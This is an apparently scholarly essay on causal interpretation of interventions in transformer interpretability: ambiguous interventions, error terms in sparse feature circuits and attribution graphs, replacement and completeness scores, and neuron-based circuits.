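If HDL and LDL have opposite effects, setting total cholesterol to Medium gives a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8, so the same instruction could help patients a great deal or do them serious harm. In the population that Spirtes and Scheines imagine, a fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, which gives an average risk of about 0.48. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because its treatment would change LDL and HDL in some particular way and researchers would report the result as the effect of total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the range of possible effects, averaging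 them by how likely each is judged to be, or answering "can't tell".

If only total cholesterol matters, a Medium total gives a heart disease risk of 0.3 however it came about. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect on heart disease determinate, but the total's effect on another outcome may still be indeterminate. In their example, HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a Medium total on that disease depends on how the total was reached. Woodward builds this idea into his account of causation, in which a variable counts as a cause of an outcome only if all, or nearly all, ways of giving it a particular value have the same effect on that outcome. The temperature of a gas passes this test as a cause of its pressure, because almost all of the vast number of molecular arrangements that share a temperature produce the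 same pressure.

Setting total cholesterol is ambiguous because the body responds to LDL and HDL separately. In a transformer, setting a single feature is ambiguous instead, because the later layers respond to the whole activation, which researchers divide into features and an error afterwards. In the example, setting x to (1, 1) gives m = 3 however one divides (1, 1) among the features and the error. Setting feature 1 to zero doesn't determine m unless one also specifies what happens to the rest of the activation.

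Whether an action changes one variable or several depends on the choice of variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives the example of two particles on a line, at positions 2 and 3. Two other numbers describe the same situation: C, twice the first position plus the second, and D, the first position plus twice the second. C is then 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to position 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C from 7 to 4 while D stays at 8 moves both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

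Spirtes admits that the positions seem to be the natural variables here, since the particles are in different places and one can push either without touching the other. He doubts that this helps with variables such as inflation and national income, which don't occupy separate regions of space. Ease of intervention doesn't help to choose between descriptions of activations either, because overwriting an activation along a feature's direction is about as easy as overwriting one of its entries.

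### Models with constraints

Dropping one of the tied variables would make the rest independently fixable again, but sometimes researchers want to keep them all. Beckers and colleagues allow this by recording definitions separately from causes. Their causal model with constraints has variables, equations and a set of allowed states, each of which gives a value to every variable, including exogenous ones. Not every endogenous variable needs an equation. To find the result of an intervention, one replaces equations with constants in the usual way and then looks for allowed states that satisfy all the equations. There may be one such state, several or none.

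An intervention on a causal model can have no solution. Suppose the weather fixes the temperature at 35 degrees Celsius, and patients get heatstroke at 40 or above. The model also has a variable for degrees Fahrenheit, which has no equation of its own. Its value is 95 because of the constraint F = 1.8·C + 32. If someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the weather equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35, and no allowed state contains both values. Under the formal rules, every prediction about this intervention is then vacuously true, including the prediction that nobody gets heatstroke. So one has to check that an intervention has a solution before relying on a prediction about it.

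An operation called disconnection, written disc(C), solves this by removing a variable's equation without putting a constant in its place. The constraint can then set the Celsius variable to 40, and heatstroke follows. Disconnecting a variable amounts to trying every value it could have and keeping those that the constraints and remaining equations permit.

Beckers and colleagues' model includes a third kind of cholesterol, very-low-density cholesterol (VLDL), which raises triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. Diet affects all three kinds. The build-up of plaque in the arteries increases with LDL and triglycerides and decreases with HDL. All of these variables have equations, but total cholesterol does not, because the constraint total = HDL + LDL + VLDL determines it.

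Suppose (with invented numbers) that HDL is 50, LDL is 120 and VLDL is 20, for a total of 190. Setting LDL to 100 brings the total down to 170 automatically. Setting the total to 170 has no solution while the equations for the three kinds stay in place. What it does depends on which of them one disconnects:

| Disconnected | Change that brings the total to 170 | Plaque |
|---|---|---|
| LDL only | LDL falls to 100 | Decreases |
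| HDL only | HDL falls to 30 | Increases |
| VLDL only | VLDL falls to 0 | Decreases, because triglycerides fall |
| All three | Any amounts that add up to 170 | Not determined |

The last row is an ambiguous intervention in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. The other rows are unambiguous because they specify which variable has to adjust.

The same choice comes up in geometry. One can describe a point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance from the origin and its angle, and a model can include all four variables. Suppose we start with the point (3, 4), which is at distance 5, and set its horizontal coordinate to 1.5. If the vertical coordinate stays fixed, the point moves horizontally to (1.5, 4). If the angle stays fixed, the point moves toward the origin to (1.5, 2). If the distance stays fixed, the point moves along a circle around the origin to about (1.5, 4.77). The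 instruction "set the horizontal coordinate to 1.5" fits all three movements, and one can distinguish them by specifying which variables are disconnected.

### One activation or two copies

An activation in the expanded graph can be treated as a single quantity, tied to its features and error by a constraint. Alternatively, it can be split into an upstream copy, which causes the features and the error, and a downstream copy, which they cause.

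In the two-feature example, earlier layers supply an equation that makes x equal to (2, 1). The SAE's encoding rule supplies the equations for the features. The error has no equation of its own, but its value follows from the constraint that the features and the error add up to x.

If we now set feature 1 to 0 and change nothing else, the earlier layers keep x at (2, 1) and feature 2 stays at 1. The constraint then changes the error from (0.4, 0.2) to (1.4, 0.2), so the error now includes everything that feature 1 used to contribute. The output measure m stays at 4 because it depends only on x.

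To get the example's original fall from 4 to 3, one has to disconnect x from the layers before it, set feature 1 to 0, and hold feature 2 and the error at their original values. The only allowed state then has x = (1, 1). Holding feature 2 is necessary because its equation takes x as input. If it changed with x, it would also fall to 0, and m would be 0.8.

With feature 2 held at 1, the error could also absorb part of the change. If it absorbed half, m would be 3.5. "Set feature 1 to zero" is therefore ambiguous and has no single effect on m. It might still have a single effect on some other measure. For example, the second entry of x is 1 whether the error absorbs all, half or none of the change, because feature 1's direction is (1, 0).

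The other treatment gives the two copies of the activation separate names:

```
x_in     = what earlier layers supply
f1, f2   = encode(x_in)
error    = x_in - decode(encode(x_in))
x_out    = f1*v1 + f2*v2 + error
m        = what later layers compute from x_out
```

The former constraint is now the equation for x_out. The arrows run from x_in to the features and the error, and from those to x_out. The variables also pass independent fixability, since a program can store x_in and x_out as separate vectors, one equal to (2, 1) and the other to (1, 1). This is therefore an ordinary acyclic causal model, and it doesn't need disconnection.

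Splitting the activation doesn't change what the causal model predicts about interventions that were already possible in the original network. If it did, the split would be a mistake. The predictions stay the same because x_out equals x_in as long as nobody intervenes on the features or the error. For example, if x_in becomes (3, 1), the features become 2 and 1.6 and the error becomes (0.04, −0.28). The features' reconstruction plus the error is (3, 1), so m is 5, as it would be without the SAE.

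The drawback is that the trained network has only one activation at this point. It doesn't calculate feature 1 and then use it to build the next layer's input. An arrow from feature 1 to x_out describes a modified network with an SAE inserted, and isn't evidence that the original network performs this step. The result m = 3 still applies to the original network, because overwriting its activation with (1, 1) would give the same answer.

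### The stop-gradient as a choice of intervention

Having two copies rules out impossible combinations, but it doesn't settle what happens to the error when a feature changes. In the equations above, the error depends only on x_in. One could instead define it with the current values of the features:

```
error    = x_in - f1*v1 - f2*v2
```

Without interventions, the two definitions always agree, but the new one adds arrows from the features to the error. The graph is still acyclic and each variable can still be fixed independently, yet setting feature 1 to 0 now changes the error to (1.4, 0.2) and leaves m at 4.

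In this version, feature 1 affects x_out both directly and through the error, and the two effects cancel exactly. Standard methods for learning causal graphs from data assume that exact cancellations don't occur, and Spirtes notes that they have probability zero in some common kinds of model. But here the subtraction in the error's definition guarantees the cancellation.

The stop-gradient in Marks and colleagues' code changes which effect the gradient measures. Without it, the error makes up for any change in a feature, so m does not respond and the gradient is correctly zero. The stop-gradient removes the arrows from the features to the error, so the gradient measures how m responds when a feature changes and the error stays the same.

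There is a good reason to prefer the second question. If the error compensates for the change, later layers receive the same vector as before. Only the split between features and error has changed, which hardly counts as an intervention on the network. Holding the error fixed subtracts v₁ from the activation, and later layers can respond to that. Choosing this question is still a decision about what to measure, though, and the network's equations don't determine it.

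Marks and colleagues score earlier layers with a pass-through gradient, which lets the error change. This is consistent with holding the error fixed when a feature changes, because both methods compute effects in the same causal model, where the error depends only on x_in. In that model, changing a feature leaves the error unchanged, while changing x_in changes both the features and the error.

### Is a sum an effect of its parts?

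The residual stream after a block is the sum of the stream before the block, the attention layer's output and the MLP layer's output. One can treat it as an effect of these three vectors or as another name for their sum.

Spirtes gives a reason to treat "the stream after block 3" as a name rather than a separate variable. In his models, causes always come before their effects, and a variable that is a function of other variables at the same moment only redescribes them. He also points out that nobody can set the original variables and the redescription independently. If "the stream after block 3" means the sum of three vectors, nobody can change it while all three stay the same, just as nobody can change total cholesterol without changing its components.

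However, a program that runs a transformer calculates the three vectors, adds them and stores the sum. A researcher can overwrite the sum without changing the recorded outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and later layers then take the overwritten vector as their input. This looks much more like the voltage clamp than like cholesterol.

The disagreement is partly about what the variable's name refers to. The variables fail independent fixability if it means "the sum of these three vectors", but pass if it means "the vector that later layers receive". How the program works can matter too. A program could add up all the earlier outputs again whenever a layer needs them, instead of storing a running total. It would compute the same function from text to predictions, but it would have no single stored vector to overwrite.

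The second meaning is more useful for patching experiments because it corresponds to what researchers actually change. The choice makes little difference to predictions about the output, however. Suppose, using single numbers for simplicity, that the stream before the block contributes 5, attention contributes 2 and the MLP layer contributes 1, for a total of 8. If the variable is just the sum, setting it to 6 is ambiguous, because it could mean lowering any of the three contributions. But later layers receive 6 in every case, so they respond in the same way, as does anything else that depends only on the sum.

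Calling the stream an effect or a sum mostly changes how one draws the graph. But when a feature is set to zero, what later layers receive depends on whether the error is held fixed, and this choice can change the feature's measured effect from −1 to 0.

### Stating the interventions

Most causal modelling assumes that every variable in the graph has well-defined interventions. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, call this "the exception, not the rule, in real data". They want to use trials carried out elsewhere to predict the effects of treatments in settings such as a hospital that has only patient records. Many variables in such records have no clear intervention that would set them to a particular value.

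Their answer, taken from the statistician Philip Dawid, is to include interventions explicitly in the model. A treatment X gets an additional variable whose possible values are "idle", meaning that nobody interferes, and "set X to x" for each permitted x. A variable without one has no defined interventions. An arrow from such a variable to another means that the two may depend on each other, without implying that one causes the other.

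With networks, the difficulty is that there are too many interventions rather than too few. Anyone can overwrite any number, and several different operations could all go by the name of setting feature 1 to zero. The same remedy works. For the two-feature example, a list of permitted interventions might read:

- Set a feature to a chosen value, keeping the other feature and the error at their values from the original run.
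- Set the error to a chosen vector, keeping both features at their values from the original run.
- Replace the whole downstream activation.

The list doesn't include recalculating the error after a feature changes, so the effect of feature 1 is −1. A list that included this step could give 0 without contradicting the first result.

Comparing two runs of a network on the same input is a very clean experiment, because the runs differ only in the overwritten value and its consequences. Baetu notes that biomedical researchers usually can't hold every relevant variable fixed, so they compare a treated group with an untreated group that is as similar as possible. But he adds that when an intervention may have changed more than its target, researchers can learn from an experiment that the intervention made a difference without learning which variable was responsible. If m falls from 4 to 3, the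 overwrite certainly caused the fall, but calling this the effect of feature 1 still depends on the rule about what stays fixed.

It also matters when researchers state the rule. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine someone who is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. A colleague does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. The first person replies that the colleague must have intervened on A as well, and accepts the experiment only when a later attempt leaves A unchanged. No experiment could refute the prediction by that standard, or the opposite theory that B causes A.

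Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people decide in this way which actions count as which interventions, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the data collected without interventions. They also show that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular if it has all of a certain set of attractive properties. They describe five non-circular rules, each of which lacks at least one of those properties.

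A researcher with an expanded graph could make the same mistake. Suppose the graph predicts that m will fall when feature 1 goes to zero, but m doesn't change. The researcher might conclude that the error term must have absorbed the change, so the experiment didn't carry out the intended intervention. Researchers can avoid this by describing the action in advance, without mentioning the result: run the network on this input, subtract v₁ from the activation at this layer and token position, and recompute everything downstream. If m then stays at 4, the prediction was wrong.

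## Error terms as causal variables

An error term meets the formal definition of a variable in a causal model, but it is an unusual one. Errors have causes in sparse feature circuits but not in the attribution graphs of *Circuit Tracing*.

### What kind of variable an error is

A feature's direction never changes, so if feature 1 in the two-feature example rises from 1 to 2, the activation gains exactly v₁. An error has no fixed direction, so in the same example it points up and to the right (0.4, 0.2) when x is (2, 1), but almost straight down (0.04, −0.28) when x is (3, 1). "The error at layer 12" refers to the result of a subtraction at that layer, rather than to something that can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

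Error terms are hard to label. Researchers usually label a feature by sorting passages of text by how active the feature is, then reading the top passages. An error term is a vector, so there is no obvious number to sort by. Sorting by the vector's length is possible, but it would mostly turn up passages that the dictionary reconstructs poorly.

The error also depends on the dictionary. Suppose we delete feature 2 from the example. The reconstruction shrinks to (1, 0), the error grows to (1, 1), and the error's contribution to m rises from 0.8 to 3, out of a total of 4, although the network hasn't changed. So an error node may matter because of something in the network, or just because the dictionary is too small. Even very large dictionaries leave substantial errors. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for a dictionary of 10 million features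 trained for an 18-layer research model, and about 21.7 percent for one of 30 million features trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The features and the error in these graphs come from the same activation and vary together. Statisticians also use error terms, to stand for unmeasured causes, but they often assume that these are unrelated to the measured causes, which would be wrong here.

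### Errors with causes and errors without

In a sparse feature circuit, earlier layers determine the activation, and the activation determines the error. Researchers can therefore trace an effect back through an error node to the features before it, even if they can't say what information passed through the node. In an attribution graph, they can't trace an effect back past an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give these nodes only outgoing edges and describe them as nodes that "pop out of nowhere". Each error is a constant recorded from a single run on one prompt.

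Recalculating the error for each input and holding it fixed give different results when something upstream changes. Suppose an MLP layer outputs its input unchanged, a transcoder for that layer has the two features of the example, and m depends only on the layer's output. The table compares an error that the researcher recalculates for each input with one fixed at (0.4, 0.2), the error's value for the input (2, 1).

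| Input to the layer | m with the error recalculated | m with the error held constant |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 6.32 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.68 |

The middle column shows what the network does. Among the inputs in the table, the right-hand column matches it only on the original one. For example, with the input (3, 1), the features rise to 2 and 1.6 and their reconstruction is (2.96, 1.28). The true error would subtract a little from the second entry, but the constant error still adds 0.4 to the first entry and 0.2 to the second.

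Edges in a sparse feature circuit are gradient estimates, which can be badly off when the network is far from linear. If researchers treat the errors and a few other quantities as constants, the remaining computation between features is linear. This simplifies the arithmetic and lets them calculate each edge exactly.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→j) is the matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer j, the predicted MLP output at layer j is

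ŷ(j) = W(1→j)·a(1) + W(2→j)·a(2) + … + W(j→j)·a(j)

Substituting these predictions for the MLP outputs gives the replacement model. It runs without the original MLP layers, so an error in one layer distorts the input to the next and the errors can compound. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

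Half is not enough for studying how the original model handles a particular prompt, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output, every attention pattern (how much each token position takes from each earlier one) and every denominator used in layer normalisation.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction plus an error, which is the recorded output minus that prediction.
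3. Keep the errors, attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, whatever else changes.

The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, some along the residual stream and some through attention heads whose patterns are frozen. An edge from an error node follows the same routes, but starts from a whole vector instead of a number times a direction. Apart from constant biases, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. For example, if a feature receives an invented 1.5 from another feature, 0.4 from a token embedding and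 0.6 from an error, its input is 2.5.

Later versions mostly use per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to the MLP layer they replace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies them to the open Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It describes the resulting direct effects as exact, but conditional on the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. Its graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one step, and also stores the transcoders' errors as constants.

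Freezing the attention patterns can leave out more of the explanation than freezing the errors. Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why attention went to that word, presumably because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model determined that B was right. Like errors, frozen attention patterns are constants copied from the original run, but they have no nodes, so the graph doesn't mark where this part of the explanation is missing.

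### What an exact match is worth

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on the prompt it was built for, because each error term is defined as the difference between the original value x and the features' reconstruction of it. Even a transcoder with no active features would match exactly, so the match is a useful check on the code but isn't evidence that the features accurately describe the model's computation.

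Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Evidence for the features therefore has to come from testing the model away from that point. They made the same small change to the original model and the replacement model and compared the effects downstream. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew considerably over further layers.

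Larger dictionaries did slightly worse at predicting the direction of these changes, and their mistakes about the size of the changes grew faster. Reconstruction improved with dictionary size, but the replacement model did not respond to changes more like the original. This weakens the case that bigger dictionaries will eventually remove the errors. The test froze attention patterns in both models, so it did not measure any further differences that come from attention.

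The same researchers also switched off individual features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. As they point out, part of this agreement is nearly automatic. The experiment changes the model along the same vector from which they calculated the direct edge, with the attention patterns frozen, so a direct edge will almost always show up. The knock-on effects, from the second feature to a third and then to the output, are a more informative test of the graph.

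Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must output "a" or "an" before "accountant". The graphs contain features for the word "accountant" that are active before the article and feed into features that promote "an". Setting these planning features to zero in the original model made the correct article less likely when it was "an" but had little effect when it was "a". Multiplying them by five on examples the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so that the planning features could only affect the output directly. This supports the intermediate step in the graph. None of these results depends on the exact match, because the researchers added the change to the MLP layer's real output and let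 the later layers respond.

### Replacement and completeness scores

If every graph matches the model exactly on its prompt, researchers need another way to measure how much the errors contribute. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. To calculate them, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide each by their total, which gives shares that sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

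The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt and passes only through features. The rest starts at error terms. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of a node's inputs that come from features or words rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

Suppose a word activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B promotes the output. At each of these three steps, 80 percent of the input comes from the previous link and 20 percent from an error. The completeness score is 0.8, because that is the non-error share at every node. The replacement score is 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because it counts only the influence that runs from the word to the output through all three steps.

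For one example prompt, the published scores are:

| Dictionary for the 18-layer model (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the first row, 39 percent of the influence on the output starts at nodes with no causes. The two dictionaries are almost equal on completeness, and the large gap in replacement probably comes from the length of the paths. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the published figures. (Real graphs mix paths of many lengths, so this is only a rough check.)

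A shorter path isn't always a better explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces all of them to features in layer 1. If the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the cross-layer graph leaves out real steps despite its better score, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that it would then be unfaithful to the mechanism. They treat the scores as a guide for comparing dictionaries and finding bad prompts, not as quantities to maximise for their own sake.

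The scores use absolute values, so they ignore cancellation and are not percentages of the output. If features add 5 to a node's input and an error subtracts 4, the error's share is 4/9, but removing the error would raise the input from 1 to 5.

Pruning lowers the scores further if everything removed counts as error. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. In a small graph, much of the "error" can therefore be features that researchers could have labelled but chose to leave out. Mazur and colleagues distinguish transcoder errors from what was left out. They never prune the nodes for transcoder errors, and they give separate nodes to the contributions lost when the calculation stops early.

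Causal graphs explain some prompts far less well than others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, the model refused, and features linked to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, and a dictionary is likely to reconstruct activations poorly on such text.

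### What the errors contain

There has been evidence since 2024 that errors aren't random noise, so it matters that they have no labels. That year, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's output more. Either the SAEs were losing something the model uses, or their errors pointed in directions that the later layers are unusually sensitive to.

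Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark looked for structure in SAE errors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a linear formula. They hypothesized that the predictable half contains features the SAE hasn't learned, and that the SAE introduces most of the other half.

Predictability alone can't settle this, because a linearly predictable error can also come from a dictionary that has the right features but gets their strengths wrong. In the two-feature example, no feature is missing, since activations of 1.25 for both features would reconstruct (2, 1) perfectly. The encoder gives 1 for each instead, and this shortfall causes the whole error. The error is still a linear function of x plus a constant as long as both features stay active.

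These studies are about SAEs from 2024, and it isn't clear that their findings carry over to transcoders, whose errors are errors in approximating what a layer computes. Arora and colleagues still cite both in 2026 as reasons to avoid learned dictionaries. Hanna and Ameisen encountered the problem in practice that same year. In one of their tasks, the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the result of a subtraction. They often found a planning feature for the answer 1, sometimes for 2 and 3, and less often for larger numbers. They say it is unclear whether the model has special representations for small numbers or the transcoders missed the features for other numbers. If the transcoders missed them, the information is in the error nodes.

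The most detailed study of what errors do inside a circuit uses the relative-clause task of Marks and colleagues, in which the model has to continue a sentence like "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb. Another team reran the task on Gemma-2-2B in 2025 and calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but much of this came from prompts on which the model barely preferred the right verb. On these prompts, the denominator m(M) − m(∅) is close to zero, so the ratio can be very large. As an invented example, if m is 1.1 for the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 10.

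When the team kept only the prompts with m(M) above 4, about a third of the total, the mean fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on roughly half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others, which suggests that a single average can hide two quite different kinds of prompt. The drop isn't a correction to the original results, because Marks and colleagues divided one average by another, which makes outliers less of a problem, and chose their nodes with a different gradient estimate.

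The team then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the experiment, whereas restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect. This would be expected if the errors in earlier layers help to compute the features in layers 18 and 19. But some of those features already indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, so restoring them might improve the model's prediction regardless of what the errors had been doing.

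The team's preferred explanation was that some features build up gradually over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer would have access to only an unfinished version of such a feature and would leave it in the error. To test this, the researchers tried to train one dictionary across many layers, but too many of its features never became active for it to be useful. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs missed, but found it odd that a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same ones on such a common task.

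Later layers may also fail on a bare SAE reconstruction simply because the network never produces such a vector by itself, regardless of what the error contained. Keeping the error would then help only by keeping the activation within its usual range. Gurnee's result is as consistent with this explanation as with the others.

The swapping experiments suggest that unfamiliar vectors are not the full explanation. When the team swapped errors between matching singular and plural sentences, the prediction shifted towards the other form of the verb. General disruption could make the model's prediction less confident, but it is hard to see why it would favour that particular alternative. Disruption could still contribute to the effect. A more direct test would split the error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder, as Engels and colleagues proposed, and restore each separately. If restoring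 the remainder accounted for the whole effect, the explanation from unfamiliar vectors would look much stronger.

### Whether a graph with error nodes explains the output

Adding a node for whatever is left over is an easy way to make a graph complete. Mazur and colleagues build graphs in which the contributions sum exactly to the target's input (less a constant) before pruning, and they measure completeness by how far the sum is off afterwards. A graph in which errors supplied everything would be perfectly complete by this measure, but it would explain nothing, because nobody could use it to tell what the model had detected in the prompt or how it would respond to another one.

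Most real graphs are much less extreme than that, but the objection applies to any path that runs through an error. An edge from a "plural subject" feature to a verb gives a reader some idea of what would happen if the subject changed, while an edge from an error to the same verb only gives a number for the current prompt, with no indication of what to expect on another. Finding the error's value also requires running the original model.

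Removing the error nodes wouldn't make the remaining nodes a better explanation. It would only hide what they leave unexplained, and might lead readers to credit the features with effects that something else caused. With the errors in the graph, researchers can calculate how much is missing, and at which layers and words. They can also recognise a prompt on which the method has failed, which is how they found the malware example.

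I think the reply is right about the full graphs, but it is weaker as a defence of the pictures that most people see. — 

The simplified diagrams of Ameisen and colleagues show groups of features that they judged noteworthy. They deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that activate when the prompt is a maths problem. Mazur and colleagues leave the error nodes out of the figure that illustrates how they build a graph. Someone who sees only the diagram can't tell that anything is missing. Scoring the diagram itself, with everything outside it counted as error, would show how much it leaves out.

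Error terms also show more usefully where an explanation is incomplete when the graph includes their causes. In the malware example, edges into the error nodes might at least have connected particular scrambled words to the refusal features, though through nodes that nobody could label. The drawback is that edges would be estimated rather than exact.

### Circuits of neurons, without error terms

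Arora and colleagues give the absence of an error term as one of their main arguments for using neurons as nodes. They answer the usual objection, that such circuits need far too many neurons, with a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

After the switch to the MLP layer's internal activations, circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A different scoring method, RelP, closed this gap. RelP treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant on the backward pass. Llama's MLP layers, for example, use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88. Freezing σ makes the slope 0.88, and multiplying that by x gives 1.76, which is the function's actual value. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, which would give 2.18 and overstate the contribution. RelP also freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators,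 and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations together, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes in these tests | 10 | 1 |
| Circuits of MLP neurons | Somewhat larger than SAE circuits | About as small as SAE circuits |
| SAEs on MLP outputs | Baseline | Slightly better |
| SAEs on the residual stream | Baseline | No improvement |

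Arora and colleagues freeze much the same quantities as a local replacement model does, but only to choose the neurons. They then test the circuit in the original model with nothing frozen. Their neurons matched SAE circuits that could also include error terms as nodes if these scored highly enough, even though each error term is a whole unlabelled vector.

The fairest comparison for MLP neurons is with SAEs on MLP outputs. In a test of MLP neurons, the attention layers aren't nodes and keep running, and faithfulness is measured from a baseline in which only the neurons are set to their average values. A residual-stream circuit has to carry everything that passes through the stream, which is harder.

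Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders. But their baseline set every neuron below a threshold to zero, which creates a new error term. Arora and colleagues complain that nobody had reported the obvious comparison, replacing the transcoder features with neurons.

They also tested whether neuron circuits are readable, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* had found matching groups using transcoders on a different model. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Turning down the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the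 model name other state capitals. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

The diagram omits 234 neurons that met the threshold for this question. The connections are also less sparse than the nodes. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement, getting above 80 percent faithfulness took about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily and call for better ways to group and describe them.

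A neuron circuit can also have a large unexplained part, but that part consists of individual neurons rather than error terms. Each unexplained neuron's activation is a single number that the network computes regardless of which dictionary anyone has trained. A researcher can sort passages of text by this activation, set it to zero without deciding how an error term should respond, and look for the same neuron on the next prompt.

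## Overlapping features and the network's own states

Changing one neuron leaves the other neurons in the same vector unchanged, but subtracting one dictionary feature's direction from an activation can also change the values the SAE computes for other features.

### How features overlap

Feature directions overlap when they aren't perpendicular. The usual measure of overlap is their dot product, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In the two-feature example it is 0.6. Real dictionaries have more directions than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. For example, an activation in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, and each dictionary that *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses for this model has 32,768 features.

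The overlap between a typical pair of features could still be small. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite a lower bound on the average squared dot product. For a dictionary of Pythia's size, this bound implies a typical dot product of at least 0.044, or an angle of at most about 87.5 degrees. Trained dictionaries don't spread their directions out this well by themselves. Miller and colleagues found that overlap was highest when nothing in training discouraged it.

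Features can also overlap in meaning, as when a dictionary has one feature for words ending in "-self" and another for "himself". This often results from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single general feature. Every "himself" is by definition a word ending in "-self", but a researcher can still set the "himself" feature to 5 and the "-self" feature to 0. The two features therefore satisfy independent fixability, but in that combination at least one label no longer describes what its feature stands for.

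An SAE can produce such combinations without any intervention. Suppose "herself" gives the activation (1, 0) and "himself" gives (1, 1), where the first entry represents "-self" and the second represents what is specific to "himself". A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active features for "himself", with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, with an activation of 1.41. The SAE's sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the general "-self" feature is inactive on "himself". This is called feature absorption. A researcher who switched off the "-self" feature to study how the network uses such words would see no effect on "himself", even though the first entry of the activation is the same for both words.

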